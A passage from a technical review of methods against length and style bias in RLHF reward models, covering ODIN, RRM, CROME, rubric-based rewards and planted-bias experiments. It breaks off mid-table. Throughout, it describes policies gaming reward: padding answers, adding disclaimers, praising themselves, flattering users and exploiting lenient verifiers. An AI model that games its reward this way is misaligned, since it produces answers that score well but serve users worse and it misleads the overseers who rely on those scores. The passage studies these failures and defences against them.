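Within a topic, a policy could still exploit the length head. The head's loss pushes its output to rise linearly with the number of tokens, so on a prompt with a large p, each extra paragraph adds about as much reward as the one before, whether or not the reader needs it. Bu and colleagues report lengths only as averages over all prompts, which would hide longer responses on these prompts.

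### Why the results for ODIN disagree

ODIN beat the ordinary reward model in Chen and colleagues' tests but lost narrowly in Bu and colleagues' (28% wins, 31% losses). The two groups tested different things. Bu and colleagues compared policies at the same training step, when ODIN's answers averaged 206 tokens and the ordinary policy's averaged 261.

Both results can be true. Suppose the judge's scores rise with length, and the ordinary policy gets 60 at 206 tokens and 66 at 261, while ODIN gets 63 and 69. ODIN is 3 points ahead at either length, but ODIN at 206 tokens is 3 points behind the ordinary policy at 261. Bu and colleagues' results fit this account. ODIN lost more often than it won on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer (26% wins, 40% losses), but won more often on the rest (30% wins, 22% losses). With about 100 prompts, however, two equally good policies might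 also produce 28 wins and 31 losses.

The preference data could explain some of the difference too. ODIN lowered the reward model's accuracy by less than a point on OpenAssistant but by more than four points on WebGPT, where Singhal and colleagues found that a reward model learned little besides length. A quality head trained on such data has little left to learn from once length is removed, and comparing responses of equal length wouldn't fix that.

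Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, ran ODIN as a baseline for their own method, which trains a reward model on altered versions of answers. According to Lamparth and colleagues, their ODIN policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.0% for the policy trained on an ordinary reward model. Because this measure controls for length, shorter answers are a weaker explanation for the gap. The starting policy scored 17.0%, so training with ODIN made it worse on this measure. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the run may have failed, for instance because of poorly chosen settings. It is also possible that ODIN does badly with this 3-billion-parameter model.

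Both re-implementations come from papers that propose a competing method, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a baseline. Chen and colleagues also had an incentive to favor their own method, although they gave their baselines a larger search. An independent group could settle the question by training several policies per reward model on the same data and comparing them at equal lengths.

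### Someone has to name the cue

ODIN and ALBM work on length because a program can count tokens, and that count goes directly into the loss. Chen and colleagues explain that no training method can reliably separate the causes of a score without outside information, so they supply a measurement for every part of the score except one and treat the remainder as quality. Any unmeasured cue therefore stays in the quality head. Removing a preference for bold text would require another head and a count of bold phrases, and there is no obvious way to count a confident tone.

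Product of experts looks like an exception because its loss doesn't mention length. In principle, the bias expert could also learn other cues that remain after the noise is added. But Shen and colleagues chose the noise with length in mind and checked only length afterwards, so their results don't show whether it learned any others.

None of the three methods corrects for cues that appear only once a policy starts optimizing the corrected score. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of the papers measured whether another cue, such as confidence or sycophancy, had increased in the trained policy. ODIN's benchmark scores and the win rates for all three methods would reveal a large loss of quality, but a policy could become more assertive or flattering without lowering either.

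## Do counterfactual examples teach a reward model to ignore style?

For cues that a program can't count, researchers have tried to teach the reward model which differences between answers should affect the score. They pair an answer with a counterfactual version that differs only in length or style, and train the reward model to score both the same.

Statisticians call this property counterfactual invariance, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply it to reward models. Let z be the value of the cue, such as the number of words, and y(z) the answer as it would have been with that value and nothing else altered. The score is invariant if

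r(x, y(z)) = r(x, y(z′)) for all z and z′

Making a score invariant to length is different from making it uncorrelated with length, because invariance requires comparing each answer with a version of itself that has the same content but a different length, rather than with other answers. Researchers can't observe that version, since someone who wrote a 100-word answer didn't also write a 50-word answer with exactly the same content. They therefore either have a language model write it or enforce a condition they can check on the answers they have.

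### What preference labels can't show

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) proved in *RRM* that ordinary preference data can fail to show whether a surface cue influenced the labels. Suppose that in every pair the better answer is also longer, by 100 tokens for each unit of quality. Let s be the difference in quality and a the difference in length, in hundreds of tokens, so that a = s. A reward model that computes the score gap as s then predicts the same labels as one that computes it as ½s + ½a, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't separate the two. They disagree only about answers that break the pattern. For example, adding 100 tokens of padding to an answer leaves the first model's score unchanged but raises the second's by half a point. A policy in training can find such answers even if the preference data contain none.

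Real data are less extreme. In the 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used, the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time, so many pairs break the pattern. A regression could separate length from quality if someone had measured quality, but it couldn't show whether the effect of length was legitimate. The label is the same whether people chose a longer answer because it contained more or because it looked more thorough.

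Wang and colleagues include this problem in their causal diagram as an arrow directly from the cue to the human label. In a footnote, they define "true" causes as whatever the user believes to be true. A method that claims to learn the causes of quality therefore has to get that information from outside the labels, such as from a named cue, a rule about relevance or a language model's opinion of what makes an answer good.

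### Equal scores at every length

Wang and colleagues first choose a cue, such as length. In theory, they split an answer into a part that would change with the cue and a part that wouldn't, and an invariant reward model uses only the unchanging part. They can't compute this split without counterfactual versions of the answer, so they enforce one consequence of invariance instead. If the unchanging part is unrelated to length, an invariant model's scores should have the same distribution for long and short answers.

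They sort answers into 10 to 30 bins by length and add a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

Here P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and the sum runs over all pairs of bins. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ in average, spread or shape, so it can detect curved length effects that a correlation might miss. The unconditional penalty compares all answers. The conditional penalty compares preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones, so long answers can still score higher on average if people prefer them more often.

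To test the method on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which a doubtful user suggests the correct answer. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and of the rejected answer in the rest, then trained a Llama-3 8B policy with PPO. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional one to 19.78%, averaged over three runs.

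The measure is lenient, because a policy that used the phrase in 49 of 50 answers would still count as free of it on that prompt. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a phrase, but the user was right every time, so a policy trained this way might still agree with a user who is wrong.

In the length experiment, Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies with the conditional penalty and 56 with an ordinary reward model, most of which also had a length penalty. The best runs with the distribution penalty scored higher, though the paper shows this only in plots.

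The method can reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained policies to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as music. Under the ordinary reward model, accuracy was about 74% whether or not a review mentioned the concept. The conditional penalty weakened the link between concept and verdict, but accuracy fell to about 58% on reviews with the concept and 61% on those without it (guessing would give 50%). The unconditional penalty raised accuracy to 88% but removed less of the bias. On Yelp reviews, however, the conditional penalty raised accuracy above 97% and almost eliminated the bias.

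Wang and colleagues describe equal distributions as "merely a necessary condition" for invariance. Suppose half the prompts are maths problems and half ask for advice. A reward model scores short maths answers 0 and long ones 1, but short advice 1 and long advice 0. Half of the short answers and half of the long ones score 1, so the penalty is zero. But changing the length moves every answer's score by one point, and a policy would learn to lengthen its maths answers and shorten its advice.

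The condition is necessary only if length and quality are unrelated in the data. If careful writers produce longer and more accurate answers, a reward model that measured only accuracy would score long answers higher, and the penalty would push it away from the correct scores.

### Answers borrowed from other questions

Robust reward model (RRM) training doesn't require naming the cues the model should ignore. Liu and colleagues take a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, add the four answers to two other randomly chosen prompts, and label 14 new pairs. In eight of them, an answer to the original prompt beats an answer to another prompt, even if people rejected the first and preferred the second when judging each for its own prompt. In the other six, both answers belong to other prompts and are labeled a tie.

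Among the eight pairs with a winner, rejected answers win as often as preferred ones, so the winners are on average no longer or better formatted than the losers. The reward model therefore can't predict these labels from token counts and has to rely on whether an answer fits its prompt. Singhal and colleagues' mismatched pairs worked in a similar way. RRM adds the ties and keeps only the difficult new pairs, those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2.

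Liu and colleagues used several reward models to label answers from Gemma-2-9b-it and trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval 2 and on MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
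| ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM without ties | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 | 8.44 |
| RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 | 8.31 |

The length-controlled win rate rose by 19 points, but the raw win rate rose by two. The RRM policy's answers were 29% shorter than the ordinary policy's and won about as many comparisons, and most of the 19 points come from the adjustment for length. Ties contributed less than a point. The comparison leaves out the starting policy, so it doesn't show how much of the growth in length RRM prevented. In best-of-64 selection, the raw win rate improved more, from 57.62% to 63.03%, and the length-controlled rate rose from 40.52% to 62.82%.

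RRM's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%, with most of the gain in difficult chat comparisons and safety. On reasoning it fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that surface cues matter less in maths and code. That could explain why RRM didn't help there, but not why it lost four points. The loss may depend on the training data. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) retrained RRM on a smaller data set with three base models and two types of reward model. RRM beat the ordinary reward model on reasoning in five of the six combinations.

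Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that training on the new pairs removes the influence of prompt-independent cues, but the labels don't guarantee this. A reward model could give a higher score to the answer that fits the prompt, equal scores if neither fits, and a higher score to the longer answer if both fit. It would get every new pair right and keep its length bias. Nearly all answers fit the prompt during policy training, so the bias would almost always apply. The shorter answers in the table suggest that real reward models don't learn this rule completely.

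Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data, and later to a random share of the candidates for best-of-N selection. The ordinary reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than RRM did.

A rule based on relevance also misses cues that refer to the prompt. For example, praise for a question about exercise makes an answer look more relevant because the praise fits only that question. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) may have the same weakness, since it trains a decoder to recover the prompt's intent from the answer and uses the decoder's error to guide the reward model. The paper reports that RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8% and that best-of-N selection produced shorter answers with higher length-controlled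 win rates.

### Rewritten answers

Choosing between two relevant answers is harder, so researchers have turned to rewriting answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) includes an example question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The original answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. A rewrite that changes quality might claim that exercise also cures asthma, while a style-only rewrite might put the same three facts in a numbered list. The table shows how different methods would label pairs built from these answers.

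| Question | Answer A | Answer B | Label | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Original | Rewrite with the false claim | A wins | CROME |
| Exercise | Original | Same facts as a list | Tie | A variant of CROME |
| Exercise | Original | A worse answer, rewritten as a list | A wins | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Exercise | Original | Good answer about garlic | A wins | RRM |
| Garlic | Original | Rewrite with the false claim | Tie | CROME |

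CROME is Srivastava and colleagues' own method. They ask a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to name five qualities that matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy. Gemini then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one quality at a time, and the better version wins. For the ties, they attach two answers to an unrelated question and train with

tie loss = −½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest when Δ is zero and rises equally in both directions.

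The standard version of CROME therefore has no training pairs that teach the reward model to score two relevant answers with the same content equally. Srivastava and colleagues tried such pairs, including plain paraphrases, but worried that paraphrasing could accidentally change an answer's quality. Attaching answers to an unrelated question requires no rewriting and gave the best accuracy on RewardBench. Rewriting the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one worked better on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model still ranks answers correctly after changes such as paraphrasing or added irrelevant text.

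Among reward models that use a 9-billion-parameter Gemma base and compare answers in pairs, the ordinary model had 60.0% accuracy on reWordBench, RRM had 64.7% and CROME had 72.7%. On RewardBench, they had 81.2%, 82.5% and 87.8%. CROME beat RRM on safety by 6 to 12 points in all six combinations of base model and reward model type, but on the difficult chat comparisons it was ahead in three and behind in three.

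CROME also did better at selecting answers. When each reward model chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 45.5% of comparisons and RRM's in 22.0%, with the rest tied. These are raw win rates, so GPT-4's own preferences for length or style could have contributed. The 2026 conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also reports significant gains for policies trained with DPO, including on AlpacaEval 2.

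Stronger selection made answers to harmful requests worse under every reward model. As N rose from 2 to 32, the attack success rate increased from 32.8% to 42.1% under the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% under CROME. CROME's better training data prevented less than a quarter of the increase seen under the ordinary model.

Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted five cues: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They looked for preference pairs in which neither answer had the cue, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the preferred answer as the winner. After fine-tuning reward models on these pairs and some ordinary chat comparisons, they checked how often the models disagreed with the majority of three people.

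Disagreement fell by 22.8 points on vagueness, 17.1 on jargon and 3.4 on length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had already favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. The cue appears only in losing answers, as it did for Zhou and colleagues' retrained judges, so the reward model learns to penalise it. Average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, but Bharadwaj and colleagues trained no policy, so it is unknown how the new penalties would affect a policy's writing.

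### Learning the split without examples

CausalRM uses neither rewritten answers nor a named cue. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to find the causes of quality inside the reward model. An encoder turns the model's internal representation of an answer into two shorter lists of numbers. One, c, should contain the causes of quality, and the other, n, should contain everything else. The score depends only on c. The encoder and the scoring head minimise

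L_pref + λ₁·K(c) + λ₂·K(n) + λ₃·L_rebuild − λ₄·L_adv

L_pref is the usual loss on preference pairs. K(c) and K(n) limit how much information each list can carry, so that c keeps little beyond what helps to predict people's choices. L_rebuild measures how well a decoder can reconstruct the original representation from both lists, which discourages the encoder from discarding information. L_adv is the error of an extra head that predicts people's choices from n. The head learns to reduce this error while the encoder learns to increase it, which removes from n whatever predicts the choices.

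Anything that helps predict people's choices, for whatever reason, therefore tends to end up in c. If people chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, length is a useful predictor, so the loss pushes it out of n and into c, the opposite of the intended split. Only the limit on c works against this, by pushing out weak predictors.

Yang and colleagues report that CausalRM was less sensitive to length and sycophancy than earlier reward models, and that policies trained on it with PPO did better on maths and dialogue. The lower sensitivity to length could occur if length was a weak enough predictor for the limit to discard. In that case, the result wouldn't show that the method can separate causes from correlates, and the same loss might keep the bias on data with a stronger length preference.

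### What the rewriter changes

It is hard to produce a rewrite that changes only one feature. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer version of the answer about exercise mentions jogging and cycling, specifies at least 30 minutes a day, and replaces stronger muscles with "muscular fortification". These changes also make the answer more specific and more technical, so a reward model that learns to score it lower may also learn to score useful detail lower.

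The model that writes the new version also adds its own style. When Bharadwaj and colleagues measure bias, they have a model rewrite the answer to add the cue, then rewrite the result to remove it, and they compare the two rewrites. Both contain the model's style, so its effect largely cancels out. In their training pairs, however, GPT-4o rewrites only the losing answer, so the reward model can improve its accuracy by penalising traces of GPT-4o's style.

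CROME's pairs are better balanced in this respect, because Gemini's text wins when it improves an answer and loses when it makes one worse. But other cues, such as length, can still correlate with quality. Gemini will probably lengthen an answer when it makes it more complete and shorten it when it removes a step, so the longer answer wins in both cases. Srivastava and colleagues recognise that length can change with a quality such as clarity, and rely on ties under unrelated questions to cancel the effect. A reward model could satisfy those ties and still prefer the longer of two relevant answers, as with RRM.

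Their theoretical result shows that a regression on pairs that differ in one quality can approximately recover the true weights, with an error that depends mainly on the number of qualities and only weakly on the number of cues. But the proof assumes that changing a quality never changes a cue, so it doesn't cover the example of clarity and length.

The choice of rewriter also affects the results. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with an open model, Gemma-3-27B, CROME's lead over RRM fell from 8.0 points to 3.2 on reWordBench and from 5.3 to 2.6 on RewardBench. They reasonably take the remaining lead as a sign that the method doesn't depend only on the rewriter's knowledge, but the switch removed about half of the lead or more.

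Invariance may be the wrong goal for some cues. The models Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models among them disagreed with people's majority vote on only about 15% of those pairs. A reward model that ignored lists would have matched those readers less well, so Bharadwaj and colleagues aim to match the rate at which people prefer a cue rather than remove the preference. In Soumik's test, however, people only slightly preferred markdown, so the human rate depends on the answers and on who is reading.

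## Do rubrics and reference answers stop style from being rewarded?

Developers can write down what makes an answer good instead of having a reward model infer it from preference pairs. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually specific to one prompt, that an LLM judge checks one by one. In rubric-based training, the judge's marks are the reward, whereas CROME used a similar list only to produce training pairs for a reward model. Developers can also have the judge compare the policy's answer with a reference answer, a known good reply to the same prompt.

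### From a checklist to a reward

For each criterion k with weight w_k, the judge returns g_k = 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R(x,y) = Σ_k w_k · g_k(x,y) / Σ_k w_k

Suppose a parent writes only that their baby has a fever. The table shows an invented rubric for this prompt and the judge's marks for a short answer and a long one.

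| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care | 4 | met | unmet |
| Asks how old the baby is | 2 | met | met |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | unmet | met |
| Recommends fluids | 1 | unmet | met |
| Suggests calling a doctor if the baby gets worse | 1 | unmet | met |
| Reward | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Headings, bold text and a confident tone earn no credit under the rubric because no criterion mentions them. A judge that gives one overall grade can raise it a little for polish, but a judge with a rubric would have to change a mark from unmet to met. A slight preference for polished text will rarely cause that change unless the judge is unsure whether the answer meets the criterion.

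The rubric offers less protection against length. Every criterion in the example rewards the presence of something and none penalizes length, so an extra sentence can gain a mark but can't lose one. The long answer ties with the short one despite omitting the most important warning, and it would score 1.0 if it added that warning after 400 words of general advice. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy makes an answer with the reminder about fluids about seven times as likely as one without it, if the two were equally likely before optimization.

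### Answers sometimes get shorter

Experiments disagree on whether rubric training lengthens answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), researchers trained a model on health questions, and its answers averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model. Training with a reward based on human-written rubrics produced answers averaging 425 tokens. The researchers caution that shorter answers don't rule out other shortcuts. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run on instruction-following prompts where validation answers shortened from 1,097 tokens to 733. This is weak evidence because the run lasted only 50 steps, the policy hardly moved from its starting point, and answer length in the training batches showed no trend.

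*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that answers grew without limit under a rubric-based reward with no length penalty, but stayed stable in length with the penalty. Training without the rubric, on the correctness of the final answer, shortened responses almost to nothing. Whether training lengthens or shortens responses probably depends on the criteria and on how much the starting policy already writes.

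### One policy, graded with and without the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had a rubric from RubricHub, a collection that language models generated from reference answers. They call the judge that marks the rubric criteria the verifier. In each domain, they trained one policy with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, but its grades were not used as rewards. On the starting policy's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong one agreed on 92% in both domains.

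A policy can get undeserved reward because the verifier marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for verifier errors by having the verifier and the panel mark the same answers against the same rubric. They looked for gaps in the rubric by having the panel's models compare the same answers with and without the rubric.

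### Errors of the verifier

The test for verifier errors looks at the criteria that the verifier has newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak verifier, the share of its new rewards that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The rise was similar, about 25 points, for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

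Some of the errors attributed to the strong verifier may be the panel's mistakes. In a separate test against human experts' marks, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the three panel models. But scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support a real difference between the verifiers. The starting policy scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

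A model then sorted all 53,447 rejected credits by the kind of mistake. In 36%, the criterion required several things and the answer contained only some of them. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. These mistakes tend to favour answers that mention many topics without stating much about any of them.

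The panel is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no other judge. They show the policy the rubric and let it write an answer, then measure the probability the policy assigns to that answer with and without the rubric in its prompt. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. Across each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak verifier's own reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so a developer could not have used it to decide when to stop training.

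### Gaps in the rubric

Even the strong verifier produced a policy that the panel's models ranked below the base model when they judged without the rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy to the base model on 85.8% of 500 medical prompts, but judges without it preferred the base model on 78.4%. On the seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy's answers 2.91 points less concise and about one point worse overall. The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

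The rubric-free prompt may have contributed to this reversal. It instructed the judges to rate conciseness and relevance separately and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. If the judges had been asked only which answer was better, they might have preferred the base model less often.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric criteria from the 500 prompts. Presence criteria, which are met when an answer contains something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which are met when it avoids errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%.

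| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Presence: a list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Presence: style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Presence: a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Presence: a mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| All presence criteria | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
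| All absence criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The largest gain was on disclaimers, which a policy can attach to almost any medical answer. The reward also included style directly, with about a ninth of the weight on criteria such as clear, jargon-free language. During training, answers to the same prompt that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while the correlation for absence criteria was zero.

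These correlations don't prove that the imbalance made the answers worse, because Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy per setting and none on a rubric with more absence criteria. They found a weaker reversal on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, and answers there grew only 1.7 times longer. But the policy tested there was trained on RubricHub, so the balance of HealthBench's rubrics can't explain why its answers grew less.

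### Criteria that make up for each other

Verbosity is an obvious possible cause of these results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and tested length directly. It measured coverage, the HealthBench score under each prompt's own rubric, and appropriateness, which is scored on physicians' criteria not used in training. One such criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and answers became four times as long.

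Shortening the answers by 42% did not change their appropriateness. A larger KL penalty restored appropriateness only when the policy had stopped learning. The researchers therefore blame the weighted sum, which lets a policy replace a difficult decision with easy additions, as the long answer in the fever example does. Before training, they edited the starting policy's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded the change in reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

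Their method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only when the answer meets everything in it:

R = Σ_j W_j · (product of g_k over group j) / Σ_j W_j

Here W_j is the total weight of group j. In the fever example, if the urgent-care warning and the question about age form one group and the other three criteria form another, the short answer still scores 0.6 but the long one drops to 0.4. Each group also has a failure clause that removes its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

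ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Both methods still score far below the untrained model's 54.1 on appropriateness because credit still adds up across groups. On the real prompt "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria. ProRubric's policy met both in 5,300 characters, still long for a worried parent.

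The damage depended on the domain. In medicine, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of comparisons, but both preferred the trained policy in writing and dialogue.

### Biases planted in the judge

An LLM judge may also reward a cue that no criterion mentions. Studying this in ordinary training is difficult, since nobody knows which biases the judge has or when the policy began to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training environment in which researchers add a known bias to the rubric score:

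reward = rubric score + α·b

The bonus indicator b is 1 if a second judge detects the planted cue and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. The cues were particular words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on each cue separately, using HealthBench and VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. They considered exploitation to have started at the first step where the bonus had clearly separated the two rewards and the cue had become common among high-scoring answers.

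The policy exploited the cue in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to use blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the planted layout on HealthBench.

| Training data | Planted cue | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
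| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how often the cue appears in answers that do the task well and in answers that don't. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, so its odds of appearing in a good answer were about half those in a bad one. Within each dataset, cues with a lower ratio took longer to discover. But with only three runs per dataset, this ordering would appear in both datasets by chance about one time in 36.

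Shapira and colleagues' growth formula implies that rarer cues should also take longer to discover. If a share p of answers contains the cue, the planted bonus adds 0.5·p(1 − p) to the covariance between cue and reward, which drives the cue's growth. This is 0.08 when one answer in five contains the cue and about 0.005 when one in a hundred does. CHERRL also suggests that the two unexploited cues may have been too rare for the policy to find in time.

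After onset, the share of answers with the cue rose by at least 40 points within 100 steps in every run except the one with the planted layout. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly to produce each cue, it succeeded in 66% of attempts at the layout and 95% to 100% of attempts at the others, so the policy may have been slow to exploit the layout because the layout was hard to write. Changing α between 0.3 and 1.0 hardly affected how fast the share grew after onset. If real judges behave similarly, a correction that only shrinks a bias will do little to slow a policy that has already started exploiting it.

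Exploitation also erased most or all of the benefit of training. On HealthBench, the starting policy scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policies that exploited words and blessing phrases scored 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, and the one that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. The planted bonus of half a point is probably larger than most natural biases, so the step counts shouldn't be read as forecasts. A language-model agent also looked for the onset in the training logs without seeing the planted bonus. Its estimates for the six runs were off by a total of 120 steps.

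### Hiding criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary, for example, can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt that has this criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, researchers hid a random share f of the criteria at each training step, always leaving at least three:

R̃(x,y) = Σ_k m_k · w_k · g_k / Σ_k m_k · w_k

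The mask m_k is 1 if criterion k stays and 0 if it is hidden. All 16 answers to a prompt get the same mask because GRPO compares them with one another. The method needs no extra judge calls. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on prompts from collections not used in training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. Overclaiming is the share of criteria that the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks as met and the stronger judge marks as unmet.

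| Domain | Criteria hidden | Stronger judge's score, peak | Average over steps 400–600 | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. On science prompts, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better policy than either dropout run had at the end, but finding the peak requires a stronger judge. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers also did worse (27.0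 against 28.2).

The researchers' analysis suggests dropout won't remove the incentive to write more. Averaged over many masks, hiding criteria multiplies every answer's advantage over the others by the same factor, 1 − f, which GRPO's rescaling cancels. The remaining effect is noise, which is greatest for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. An answer that meets every criterion still scores 1.0 whichever ones are hidden. Dropout should therefore discourage narrow tricks more than it discourages exhaustive answers. It did keep the writing more varied on science prompts. Late in the run without dropout, every answer to those prompts hit the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

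Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because the copies that remain keep rewarding the same behaviour. If three criteria reward the same thing, hiding each with 50% probability hides all three only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. It further improved the stronger judge's scores in both domains and at all three model sizes, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. These experiments used one training run per setting.

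### Repairing a rubric before training

Dropout leaves the rubric's gaps in place. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for them before training starts. In their method, RubricArmor, one model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, if the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the city, the answer might name Paris but place it in Asia. A separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are kept. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a revision.

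Yang and colleagues first used the rubrics to pick the better of two answers. RubricArmor's rubrics picked correctly 77.09% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 73.97% for the best existing method, ChasingTail, and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a bad answer. The number of criteria barely grew (from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric on one benchmark), so the improvement didn't come from longer checklists.

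They then trained three policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 user queries and measured their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting policy | Raw win rate, before | Raw, after | Length-controlled, before | Length-controlled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
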